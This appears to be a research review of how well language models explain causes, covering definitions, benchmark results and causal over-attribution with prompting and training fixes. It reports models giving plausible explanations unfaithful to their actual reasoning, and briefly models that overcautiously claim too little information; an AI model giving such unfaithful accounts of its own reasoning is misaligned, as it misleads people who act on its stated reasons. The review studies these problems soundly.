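# Evaluating causal explanations from language models at scale

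## What is a causal explanation, and what makes one correct?

A causal explanation is a statement of what caused an effect, or of how a given cause led to it. "The road closed because of ice" is one, and so is an engineer's account of how a coding mistake crashed a server. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write explanations like these for students, doctors and programmers, and the explanations are fluent whether or not they are correct. To find out how often they are correct, we can pay people to read them, which is slow and expensive, or check them with a formula, another model or an experiment. To compare these methods, we first need to define "correct", and the definition depends on which question the explanation answers.

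### Three tasks

People ask "why?" to learn different things, including what caused an outcome and how the cause produced it. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) separates finding the causes of a given effect from understanding the mechanism, meaning the steps or general facts by which a cause produces its effect. It separates both from measuring the effects of a given cause, where Holland thought statistics had most to offer. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) makes a similar distinction between causal attribution, where a model must find the event or factor responsible for an outcome, and causal explanation generation, where it must say why a known cause has its effect.

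In explanation generation, the model is given a cause and an effect and explains how they are linked. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a financial crisis that left many people homeless and was followed by a rise in suicides. A reasonable explanation is that homelessness makes a suicide attempt much more likely. Attribution is more open because the cause isn't given. For example, a programmer who sees a test fail wants to know which line of code caused the failure, and there may be thousands of candidates.

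A model can also explain its own output, as when a bank asks a model why it marked a loan application as risky. The effect is the model's output and the cause is somewhere in its computation, so knowing a lot about loans is not enough to check the explanation. The checker needs access to the model, or at least needs to be able to run experiments on it.

### Tom and the copper block

In one item from *e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022), a collection of cause-effect pairs with explanations, Tom holds a copper block in his hand and heats it on a fire. His fingers feel burnt immediately. The accompanying explanation is "Copper is a good thermal conductor."

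Here are some worse explanations of the same event:

- "Copper is a good electrical conductor." This is true but irrelevant, since no current flows through Tom.
- "Copper stores more heat, gram for gram, than other metals." This sounds like physics and would matter if it were true, but aluminium stores more than twice as much.
- "The fire heated the block." This is true and relevant but incomplete. It leaves out how the heat got from the flame to Tom's hand.

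Real models make such mistakes. Du and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to explain causes. In one case, a man wanted to prevent cancer, and his doctor told him to eat more foods with vitamin C. GPT-2 answered that vitamin C is an amino acid found in many foods. This is false, and even if it were true, it wouldn't connect vitamin C to cancer.

Whether an explanation is good also depends on the cause and effect it is meant to connect. The sentence about thermal conduction explains why designers put copper tubes in a computer that sheds heat badly, but not why a heated copper block turns dark, which happens because of oxidation. Du and colleagues showed their annotators this second pairing as a mistake to avoid. A grader who sees only the explanation can therefore check whether it is true, but not whether it explains why the cause leads to the effect.

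### Intervention, confounding and counterfactuals

One influential account of why thermal conduction is relevant and electrical conduction is not relies on intervention, which means changing one factor from outside and letting the rest of the system respond. On the interventionist account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. A good explanation therefore describes what would have happened if things had been different. The entry's standard example of a bad explanation is that a man did not get pregnant because he took birth control pills. He would not have become pregnant without the pills either, so they do not explain the outcome.

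Tom's case works the same way. If the copper were diamond, which conducts heat even better but hardly conducts electricity, his fingers would still burn. If it were brick, which conducts heat poorly, he could hold on for a good while.

Interventions matter because observation alone can mislead. Chen and colleagues use the example of exercise and weight, where diet affects both. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 200 people eat carefully, and that weight depends on diet alone, so the careful eaters are slim and the others are not. If 80 of the careful eaters exercise but only 20 of the others do, then 80 of the 100 people who exercise are slim, compared with 20 of the 100 who don't. Exercise appears to have a large effect on weight, although it has none in this example. This is called confounding, a correlation between two things that arises because something else affects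 both.

An intervention exposes it. Make all 200 people exercise and 100 of them are slim; forbid all of them to exercise and 100 are still slim. The usual notation marks the difference with the word "do":

P(slim | exercise) = 0.8, but P(slim | do(exercise)) = 0.5.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case if some factor had been different. Anna, one of the 200, eats carefully, exercises and is slim. In this invented group, she would be slim even if she had not exercised, so "Anna is slim because she exercises" is false, although she is slim and does exercise. Courts ask the same kind of question in the "but-for" test, when they consider whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did.

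Zhao and colleagues point out that in many tests of language models, "intervention" means only an action described in a text. The model has to predict the action's outcome, and nobody changes a real system.

### What a grader can check

Whoever or whatever does the grading, there are at least four things to look for.

- The cause is real. Du and colleagues warn annotators off pairs like "Jerry suffered from cancer" and "Jerry consulted many artists". No explanation can rescue a link that does not exist.
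- The mechanism is right. The claim about copper's heat storage fails here.
- No needed step is missing. "The fire heated the block" fails here.
- Nothing irrelevant is added. Electrical conduction fails here, even when it comes tacked on to a correct explanation.

How much each check matters depends on the task. In the Tom example, the item supplies both cause and effect, so a grader can mostly assume the cause is correct. In attribution, the model has to identify the cause, so the grader mainly checks whether that cause is right.

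The check for missing steps is the hardest to define. Strictly, even the explanation on file omits that the fire heats the block and that hot metal injures skin. Du and colleagues say they wanted plausible explanations and did not assume they were exhaustive or self-sufficient. Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that more relevant detail is always better, and fault a famous model of the nerve impulse for leaving out the molecular workings of the channels it describes. Others reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least not harm it. A grader needs instructions about what the reader already knows, because two careful graders with different readers in mind will disagree.

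A rubric is a written list of criteria for a grader. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) wrote a rubric for explanations of software failures, with six pass/fail items. Two items concern causes, namely whether the explanation identifies the right problem and whether it gives a clear causal chain. The others cover concrete next steps, references to the code, readability and brevity. Each pass earns one point, so a short, readable explanation that cites the code and recommends a definite fix could score four out of six even if it identifies the wrong problem. This supports Porbeck and colleagues' advice against reducing quality to one number.

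### Plausible, correct, faithful

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader, whether or not it is true. Correctness is whether the explanation is true and explains the effect. Faithfulness applies only when a model explains its own output, and means that the explanation identifies what caused that output.

Suppose we give a model Tom's case as a multiple-choice question, and it picks the burnt fingers over the option that the block stays the same. Asked why, it writes that copper conducts heat well. This explanation is plausible and correct, but it is unfaithful if the model picked the answer only because "fire" and "burnt" often occur together in its training text. Checking the physics would not reveal this. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that a model can reach the same conclusion as a sound explanation in a different way. Conversely, if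 the model relied on the false claim about heat storage, an explanation that reports that claim is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one is most clearly dangerous when someone acts on the stated reasons. For example, a judge might read a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assume the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

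An explanation can help people make better decisions without being correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls for a test that the explanation could fail. In its example, a description of a model as deciding to soften bad news reads well but may still be unfaithful. Testing the description requires deriving predictions from it and comparing them with what the model does under intervention. Every such test is indirect, because nobody can look up a model's reasoning, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that conclusions about faithfulness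 can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to be useful will leave something out.

### Scores and agreement

Reference-based scoring compares an explanation with a reference explanation that people wrote or approved. Reference-free scoring uses no reference. Reference-based scoring can be crude if it only counts shared words. "Copper is a good electrical conductor" matches five of the six words in the reference for Tom's burn, while "Heat passes quickly through the metal to his hand" matches none.

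A model grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model prompted to score another model's output, usually with a rubric. It can work with or without references.

To find out whether a grader is any good, researchers compare its verdicts with human ones. For scores on a scale they often report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is high when the grader gives high scores where people do. A grader can correlate perfectly with people and still be too generous throughout. For yes/no verdicts the simplest measure is the share of cases where the two agree, but this flatters any grader when most of the explanations are good. Cohen's kappa corrects for that by subtracting the agreement that chance would give:

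kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a person and a model grader each judge 100 explanations. Both accept 70, both reject 10, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects, so they agree on 80%. Each accepts 80 of the 100, and two raters accepting at random at that rate would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If we take the person's verdicts as the truth, the validity rate (the share of explanations that human raters accept) is 80%. Although the grader agrees with the person on 80% of the explanations, it accepts 10 of the 20 invalid ones, so its false-positive rate (the share of invalid explanations that it accepts) is 50%.

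Correcting for chance agreement can change how a published result looks. Porbeck and colleagues had 12 people judge 24 explanations of software failures written by gpt-5-mini, and compared their verdicts with those of three model graders. They call model graders a reliable proxy on their causal criteria. On whether the causal chain was clear, Grok-4.1-fast agreed with the human labels 77% of the time. But the people passed 78% of the explanations on this point and Grok passed 98%, so chance alone would also give about 77% agreement. Kappa is therefore roughly zero, and it is about the same for the other two graders, DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-5-mini. So the 77% is no evidence that Grok can tell a clear causal chain from a muddled one. These results don't prove the graders useless, because the sample was small, few of the explanations were bad, and the 12 people were unanimous on only 4 of the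 24.

### Why correctness is hard to establish

Even with a good rubric and a careful grader, two difficulties remain. One is that several different explanations can be right. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026), a set of 15,000 "why" questions, asks why Katarina Barley, a German politician, would not need a visa to travel to the UK. The acceptable answers are that German citizens do not need one, that she holds diplomatic status, and that she is also a UK citizen. A grader given only one of these answers would mark the others wrong. *CommonWhy* therefore lists several answers where possible and uses GPT-4o as a grader to accept any response that is logically equivalent to one of them. The grader would still reject a correct explanation that nobody had thought to list.

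The other, deeper difficulty is that saying a cause produced an effect in a particular case means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which we can never observe. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. If a child spends fourth grade on a new arithmetic course, we can see the child's test score at the end, but we can never see the score the same child would have got on the old course.

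Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can test directly. One is to assume that things stay the same from one trial to the next. When we flick a light switch and the light comes on, we conclude that the switch did it because we assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. The other is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect in a single case, by teaching some children the new way and others the old. That can show that the new way works better on average, but not that it helped a particular child.

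The assumption of sameness is easy to grant for Tom, since one copper block behaves much like another. A bankruptcy or a war has no second copy to test, so a grader has to rely on general knowledge and on how coherent the explanation is, which is uncomfortably close to grading plausibility. A language model's own answer is more like the light switch, because anyone with access can change one detail of the question, run the same model again and see whether the answer changes.

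## How often do language models explain causes correctly?

How often language models explain causes correctly depends mostly on whether they have to find the cause themselves. As early as 2023, raters accepted most of the explanations the better models wrote when the prompt supplied both cause and effect. Models usually do worse when they must work out what caused what, and how much worse varies greatly by task. Most of the human-judged results date from 2022 and 2023, so they come from models far weaker than those in use in December 2026.

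### e-CARE (2022)

Du and colleagues built e-CARE by starting with the explanations, which is unusual. They took 19,746 general statements similar to "Copper is a good thermal conductor" from an existing database and asked annotators to invent a cause and an effect that each statement would explain. Annotators could skip any statement they had no use for. This produced 21,324 multiple-choice questions, each with an explanation.

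Ten volunteers then checked 200 of the explanations, three volunteers to each. On average they accepted 89.5%, and they agreed well (kappa 0.83). For the models, three workers judged each explanation, with 200 explanations per method. They saw it next to its cause and effect and marked whether it could explain the link. They accepted 20% of the explanations from GPT-2 trained on e-CARE, and 26.5% when Du and colleagues trained it to answer the multiple-choice questions at the same time. They accepted 0% from an older kind of network that lacked GPT-2's earlier training on web text.

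The 89.5% measures how good the reference explanations are, and about one in ten fails. It isn't a human score on the task, because each explanation came first and an annotator wrote the pair to fit it. A person who had to explain the same pairs from scratch might do better or worse.

### WikiWhy (2022)

Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *WIKIWHY*, took more than 9,000 causal claims from Wikipedia articles and had crowdworkers turn each into a "why" question and then explain the link. In their example, the question is why rainfall is declining in the Tigris and Euphrates basin. The answer is climate change, and the explanation has to cover how climate change reduces the rainfall.

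When the prompt gave both cause and effect, 66% of the explanations from GPT-3 (davinci-002) were correct. When the prompt gave only the question, so that GPT-3 had to find the cause and explain it, 14% were correct. The paper's abstract reports a score of 38.7%, which comes from a setting where a search program found a Wikipedia passage, another program extracted the answer from it, and GPT-3 wrote only the explanation.

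Three undergraduates judged 50 explanations per setting and passed an explanation only if it was complete and satisfying. The samples are small, so the scores are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 78% for the score of 66%, and about 7% to 26% for the score of 14%. These intervals don't overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between the scores.

We can use the gap to estimate roughly how often GPT-3 found the right cause. If it explained 66% of the pairs correctly once it had the right cause, then an overall score of 14% implies that it found the right cause about 21% of the time (0.14 / 0.66). The same calculation gives about 59% for the setting with the search program. Both estimates assume that an explanation of a wrong cause is never marked correct, and that the questions GPT-3 can answer are no easier to explain than the rest.

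The undergraduates also checked the explanations for untrue or illogical conclusions. When GPT-3 was given the cause, all of its explanations were fluent and 96% were free of such errors, but a third still failed as explanations. Often GPT-3 had only restated the pair. When asked why A leads to B, it wrote that B happened because of A. When it had to find the cause itself, 72% of its explanations were free of these errors, but only 14% were correct. So many of the failures were sensible accounts of the wrong thing, and a reader who didn't know the answer would have had little reason to object. Ho and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty lies in finding the answer to begin with.

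### ChatGPT on e-CARE (2023)

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, gave the e-CARE explanation task to newer models in spring 2023. They fine-tuned two open models (trained them further) on e-CARE examples and prompted OpenAI's models without this training. They judged 100 explanations per model on whether each could explain its cause-and-effect pair, but they don't report in their methods section how many people rated each one.

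| Source of the explanations | Rated by | Sample | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Du and colleagues | 200 | 20% |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned | Gao and colleagues | 100 | 63% |
| FLAN-T5 11B, fine-tuned | Gao and colleagues | 100 | 66% |
| text-davinci-003 | Gao and colleagues | 100 | 83% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Gao and colleagues | 100 | 82% |
| GPT-4 | Gao and colleagues | 100 | 85% |
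| e-CARE reference explanations | Du and colleagues | 200 | 89.5% |

The rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is far too large to be due to chance. Chance could easily explain the differences among the OpenAI models, since the 95% interval around GPT-4's score is about 77% to 91%. The references' score of 89.5% falls within that interval, which is consistent with the paper's conclusion that ChatGPT is "a good causal explainer". But different people rated the references a year earlier, and they may have been stricter or more lenient.

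Length may also have helped the OpenAI models, which wrote fuller explanations. The e-CARE references are single short sentences, and the fine-tuned models imitated them, sometimes only repeating the events in the question. A yes/no question about whether a text can explain a link probably favors longer answers, because one good sentence can be enough for a "yes" even if the paragraph also contains a mistake.

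### Why it helps to be given the cause

Gao and colleagues gave the model a cause and an effect, then asked "why the cause can lead to the effect?" In one example, a man falls unconscious after an assailant strikes him on the head. The model only has to find something that connects the blow with unconsciousness, not decide whether the blow was responsible. That is a much smaller search than considering everything that makes people pass out. The wording also helps, since "copper", "fire" and "burnt" together point fairly strongly to heat conduction.

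A model also loses no points for agreeing too readily, because every pair of events in the test is supposed to be causally linked. This makes a model like GPT-4 look better than it is, since Gao and colleagues also found that it often affirmed causal links that didn't exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks about 100 pairs of events, 30 of which have no causal link, and the model explains all 100 anyway. If it explains 85% of the real links correctly, about 60 of its 100 explanations are right. So we shouldn't take the 85% as the chance that an explanation is correct when the user may be wrong about the cause.

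In a small industrial experiment, language models that were given the cause usually explained it faithfully. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) uses a detector to decide whether an odd reading comes from the industrial process, the instrument or the data connection, and a small language model to put that decision into words. The author rated 50 of these explanations and found that 46 were true to the decision and its evidence, while 5 contained an unsupported claim. Even llama3.2, one of the smallest models, rarely broke the rules for what an explanation should look like. But the two smaller models mostly restated what the cause meant and quoted a measurement in only about 15% of their explanations, so they had few chances to make a mistake.

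### When the model has to find the cause

Several benchmarks from 2026 require the model to identify the cause itself. They score answers against an answer key, so their percentages are not validity rates and aren't directly comparable with those above.

In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models why an AI agent had failed. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, often using tools such as a search engine. The correct answer was the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the final result right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 13 models, identifying that step 41.1% of the time, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 identified it 32.7% of the time, and its accuracy fell from about 40% on runs of up to five steps to 24% on runs of eleven or more.

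These scores are low partly by design, since Liu and colleagues threw out every run on which four models agreed about what had gone wrong. The human annotators also found the task hard, agreeing on the responsible step 78% of the time before they discussed their disagreements.

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a multiple-choice test in which the model reads a short passage and answers questions about it. In the paper's example, a patient has a blocked heart artery. A discovery question asks what starved the heart muscle of blood. An intervention question asks what to expect if doctors reopen the artery, and a counterfactual question asks whether less muscle would have died if doctors had found the blockage at the first screening. The test has 4,145 passages, each with one question of every type. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%.

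| Accuracy without worked examples | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (a small model) | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |

Finding a cause that the passage contains is close to solved, even for the small model. Gemini 3 Pro trails people by about 2 points on discovery and 18 on counterfactuals. Worked examples in the prompt raised its counterfactual score to 77.5%, still below people's score.

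Gemini 3 Flash also made different kinds of errors on different types of questions. When it got a discovery question wrong, it most often chose a true fact from the passage that was unrelated to the effect. On counterfactual questions, about half of its wrong choices were statements that the passage didn't support.

Li and colleagues kept a cause-effect pair only if three leading models, without seeing the passage, all judged that the events had no inherent causal link. General knowledge therefore helps little on their questions, whereas e-CARE depends on it almost entirely, and a model could easily do well on one and poorly on the other. The answer key for the intervention and counterfactual questions is also less reliable than it looks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers and people corrected them. Nobody observed what happened to a patient, so the scores show only whether a model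 draws the conclusion that careful readers would draw.

CommonWhy, a collection of "why" questions about real people and places, is the nearest successor to WikiWhy's question-only setting. Toroghi and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 did best, at about 68%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 57% to 60%. Models scored slightly lower on obscure subjects than on well-known ones, although the questions required the same reasoning, so some failures come from not knowing the facts. GPT-4o marked the answers, so the accuracy of these figures depends on its marking.

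### Predicting published economics findings

Causal questions in economics are harder to settle by reading or common sense. Raising the minimum wage may cut employment in one place but not in another. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,490 findings from 2,595 studies in leading economics and finance journals. A language model reads a description of the setting and predicts whether the study found a positive, negative or mixed effect, or no significant effect.

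*Benchmarking LLM Causal Reasoning with Scientifically Validated Relationships* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) reported 40,379 test items and a best score of 57.6% among eight models. These older figures are still in circulation, but the benchmark has changed a lot since then. The October 2026 version tests 19 models and has a best score of about 84%. The tasks differ as well as the models, so the rise in the best score doesn't measure progress.

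In the latest version, Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.9% on economics and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.1% on finance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73% on economics and 76% on finance. A simple word-counting classifier reached about 47%, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the models' scores. The models were much worse at predicting findings of no significant effect, with an accuracy of only 19% across all 19 models.

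Lee and colleagues then added a related study's result to the prompt. For example, a model might be told that a higher subsidy raised insurance take-up in a Chinese province, and have to predict the result for an American insurance exchange. Mean accuracy over 415 such pairs was 74.75%, only about five points above the 70% that copying the related study's answer would score. On the 124 pairs where the two studies disagreed, and the models needed to judge whether the related result applied, adding it lowered mean accuracy from 56% to 44%.

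This average covers a wide range of models, including one with only a billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 81% of the disagreeing pairs right, and GPT-5.2 got 48%. The questions are also hard for experts. Three economists answered ten questions per task and scored 47% on the disagreeing pairs, compared with 36% for the commercial models on the same questions. On the plain prediction task, the economists did worse than the models. With so few questions, I would treat both comparisons only as a hint that the published result is often hard to guess.

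### Models released in 2026

No published study appears to report how often human judges found free-text causal explanations by models released in 2026 to be correct. *EconCausal* includes models from that year but scores only the predicted direction of an effect. The September 2026 survey by Zhao and colleagues still relies on Gao and colleagues for how well models explain causes. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) includes human ratings of counterfactual answers, but uses them to check an automatic scorer. The 2026 industrial experiment also includes human ratings, but its models, such as llama3.2, came out earlier and received the cause from the detector.

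Newer models would probably do at least as well as GPT-4 when given the cause, but e-CARE can measure little further improvement because raters rejected a tenth of its reference explanations. Small samples also make differences between models hard to detect. Researchers would need about 700 rated explanations from each model to distinguish a validity rate of 85% from one of 90%, with the customary 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With three raters per explanation, as Du and colleagues had, a single comparison would require about 4,200 human judgements.

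## Why do models explain causes that are not there, and what helps?

GPT-4's 85% validity rate on e-CARE covers only pairs of events with a real causal link. When Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of events from news reports that had no causal link, it usually answered that there was one. Asserting a causal link where there is none is called causal over-attribution, or causal hallucination in some papers. It leads to bad explanations because a model that accepts a false link can nearly always generate some support for it.

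### GPT-4 on news reports

The main test used EventStoryLine, a collection of news reports in which annotators marked events and the causal links between them. The model was given a sentence and asked whether two events in it were causally related. GPT-4 recognised 94.7% of the causal pairs but only 41.4% of the non-causal ones. Most pairs in the collection are non-causal, so 27% of the pairs that GPT-4 called causal were causal. In Causal-TimeBank, a similar collection where causal pairs are much rarer, the figure was 6%.

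One sentence describes a man who lost his job, walked into his former office with a shotgun, shot three people and fled. Asked about "walked" and "fleeing", one of the OpenAI models reasoned that people flee from intimidating situations, that walking into the office was such a situation, and that the walking therefore caused the fleeing. The rule is true, but it doesn't apply to a gunman running from the police.

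Gao and colleagues sorted 100 errors from each model by hand. GPT-4 made up a condition to support a causal link in 45 of its errors, compared with 31 for the older text-davinci-003. Only 9 of GPT-4's errors came from wrong general knowledge, so better general knowledge did not stop it from inventing details about the case.

Multiple-choice tests can hide the problem because a model only needs to pick the more likely option. On COPA, a set of 1,000 questions about everyday events, GPT-4 picked the right cause or effect from two options 98.1% of the time. But when Gao and colleagues showed it each option separately, it rejected only 38.5% of the wrong ones.

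Some of these errors are debatable, though. In one e-CARE item, a teacher wants students to think spontaneously, and "elimination processes" are adopted to achieve that. The answer key labels the two events as not causally linked, but wanting something is an ordinary reason for taking steps to get it. In the original multiple-choice question, this option only had to be worse than the other one. Over-attribution on e-CARE and COPA may therefore be somewhat less common than the scores suggest.

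### Better judgement or just more yeses?

A model can improve its accuracy on causal pairs simply by answering yes more often. One check is to average its accuracy on causal and non-causal pairs, since a model that always answers yes scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%. On EventStoryLine, GPT-4 averaged 68% and text-davinci-003 averaged 71%. GPT-4 was therefore no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, but it answered yes much more often.

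The same calculation helps with the prompts that Gao and colleagues tried on text-davinci-003:

| Prompt | Causal pairs correct | Non-causal pairs correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 74.4% | 67.7% | 71% |
| 6 worked examples (2 causal, 4 not) | 98.4% | 18.2% | 58% |
| 52 worked examples (4 causal, 48 not) | 71.7% | 77.0% | 74% |
| Asking for a "one-step" causal link | 44.4% | 91.7% | 68% |
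| Asking a counterfactual question | 98.5% | 0.8% | 50% |

Six worked examples made the model answer yes to almost everything, although four of the six were non-causal. Gao and colleagues suggest that examples bring out what the model already does best, recognising causal pairs, but they didn't test this. The "one-step" wording made the model reject more than half of the real causes. Only the 52 examples raised the average, by about three points.

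### Where the tendency comes from

Gao and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the text models learn from. People write that a storm led to a power cut, but they seldom write that the storm did not cause the local election. A model trained on such text gets many examples of causal links and few statements that a link is absent. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The models did better on links stated with phrases such as "lead to" than on links the text only implied, and swapping one causal phrase for another in the prompt changed their answers. Gao and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly by training a model on text with more statements that a link is absent.

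This also can't be the whole explanation. The model text-davinci-002 had learned from ordinary text too, but on e-CARE it recognised only 18.5% of the causal pairs and rejected 95.2% of the non-causal ones.

Preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer, may strengthen the tendency to explain causes that are not there. Gao and colleagues tested this by giving FLAN-T5-Large, a small open model, preference training on public data from Anthropic. Its accuracy on non-causal pairs in EventStoryLine fell from 18.6% to 1.5%. In the training data, only about 10% of the "why" questions contained the word "not", and "yes" appeared about twice as often as "no" in the preferred answers.

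This is better evidence than a correlation, but FLAN-T5-Large was already labeling most non-causal pairs as causal. Among OpenAI's models, accuracy on non-causal pairs in EventStoryLine rose from 43.1% to 67.7% when preference training turned text-davinci-002 into text-davinci-003. It fell to 54.4% in gpt-3.5-turbo, after further training on conversations. The effect of preference training probably depends on the data and the model.

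Models may also mistake time order for causation. *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (Zhao and Yan, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who argued that an actress should stay at a treatment centre until a judge approved her placement. Two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama3.2-1B, answered that the arguing caused the approval. But "until" only sets a time limit, and the judge had not yet approved anything. Gao and colleagues found that 16 of GPT-4's 100 errors involved basic relations between events, which include time order but also one event being part of another. So time order probably explains only a small share of GPT-4's errors.

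### Causal neglect

Some models make the opposite mistake, answering that there is too little information to infer a cause when the text contains enough. Zhao and colleagues call this causal neglect in their 2026 survey. They give Alibaba's Qwen models as the example and suggest that later training, such as training to follow instructions, may have made the models too cautious.

In *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test with equal numbers of causal and non-causal pairs. Their results imply that, on texts of under 300 words, Qwen2.5-14B got about 40% of the causal pairs and 89% of the non-causal pairs right. A version of the same model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got about 76% of the causal pairs and 40% of the non-causal pairs right. Later training had reversed the bias, which makes it hard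 to attribute either failure to ordinary text alone.

The bias also depends on the text. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured causal pairs by 4 points in texts of under 300 words and by 47 points in texts of 600 to 1,000 words. When Zhao, Li and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step, it favoured non-causal pairs by 47 points in the short texts. A prompt that corrects over-attribution in one document could therefore make the model miss real causes in another.

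### Prompts that build a causal structure first

Zhao, Li and colleagues tried replacing the direct question with two narrower ones. Suppose that a news report mentions that police charged a man with murder and that he is in custody. Their method works as follows:

1. Ask the model which event came first, and whether it made the later one happen.
2. Ask whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one, if everything that the earlier event did not affect had stayed the same.
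3. Put each question to GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen2.5-14B five times, and work out the share of the ten answers in which the later event happens.
4. Call the link causal if the share is higher with the earlier event than without it.

For example, using invented numbers, if the man ends up in custody in nine of ten answers with the charge and three of ten without it, the charge counts as a cause under this method. It would also count as a cause if he ended up in custody in four of ten with it and three of ten without it.

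Averaged over texts of different lengths, accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 68.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 69.3% for Qwen2.5-14B when asked directly. The average gap between causal and non-causal accuracy fell to 11.6 points, from 23.8 and 28.3. These are useful gains, but they take 20 answers per pair, and some of the improvement may come from combining two models with opposite biases. The study scores the yes/no answers but not the explanations.

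Another method, Dr.ECI, divides the work further, using separate prompts for exploring possible causes, looking for intermediate events, and reasoning about direct and indirect links. This requires a model that can handle each part. When Zhao and Yan ran Dr.ECI with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model answered yes for every pair of events.

Simpler prompts can help on other tasks. *CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) compared six prompting methods on questions about causes in the news. Accuracy was 49% with a plain prompt, 62% with step-by-step reasoning and 71% with a few worked examples. Worked examples did best here but made results much worse on EventStoryLine, so a prompt that works on one causal test may fail on another. These gains, too, were measured on fixed answers, not free-text explanations.

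### Training on a larger model's explanations

Zhao and Yan trained small models on written reasoning as well as on the answers. A large Qwen3 model wrote two demonstrations, one causal and one non-causal. Llama3.1-8B followed them to write similar reasoning for thousands of training pairs, and Zhao and Yan kept only the reasoning that led to the right answer. The small model rewrote this reasoning in its own style before being trained on it.

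Training Qwen2.5-1.5B with written reasoning cut the gap between its causal and non-causal accuracy from 83.5 to 6.3 points and raised the average of the two from 53% to 66%. Training on yes/no labels alone left a gap of 66.7 points and an average of 57%, so the written reasoning accounted for most of the improvement. The improvement carried over to two other collections of text, and misleading hints in the prompt lowered the average only to 63%.

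This is a real improvement in judgement, but the trained model still said yes to 37% of the non-causal pairs. Zhao and Yan measured only the final yes/no answers. Their printed examples show better explanations after training, including one that correctly treats the "until" in the actress's case as a time limit, but a few examples can't show how often explanations improve.

In *Causal Distillation*, Muhebwa and Osman (2025) trained three models with roughly one to two billion parameters to imitate GPT-4's explanations of why evidence supports or contradicts claims about the climate. The trained models scored between 0.86 and 0.91 out of 1 for similarity to GPT-4's text. Muhebwa and Osman report no scores for the same models before training, so we can't tell how much training increased the similarity. The trained models left out steps, for example by mentioning carbon dioxide without saying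 how it warms the planet, and sometimes reversed cause and effect.

Similarity to GPT-4 is also a questionable target. In the paper's example, the claim is that sea ice is declining in both the Arctic and the Antarctic. GPT-4 writes that Antarctic ice grew for decades and then shrank quickly, and describes this as "establishing a clear causal link to the claim". But shrinking ice is evidence that the claim is true, not a cause of the decline. A small model trained on such text could learn to describe evidence as a cause.

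### Putting an explicit causal model into words

In both kinds of training, a language model still determines what caused what. In *Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)*, Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2026) instead use fixed rules to derive an explanation from a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each quantity depends on its direct causes.

Suppose that rain makes soil wetter, and that wet soil and fertiliser both increase a harvest. One field had little rain and the usual amount of fertiliser, and its harvest was poor. In outline, the procedure checks the direct causes of the harvest and finds dry soil, then checks what determines soil moisture and finds too little rain. It produces the explanation "The harvest is poor because the soil is dry, and the soil is dry because little rain fell." This explanation separates the direct cause from the indirect one and gets the direction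 of each effect right.

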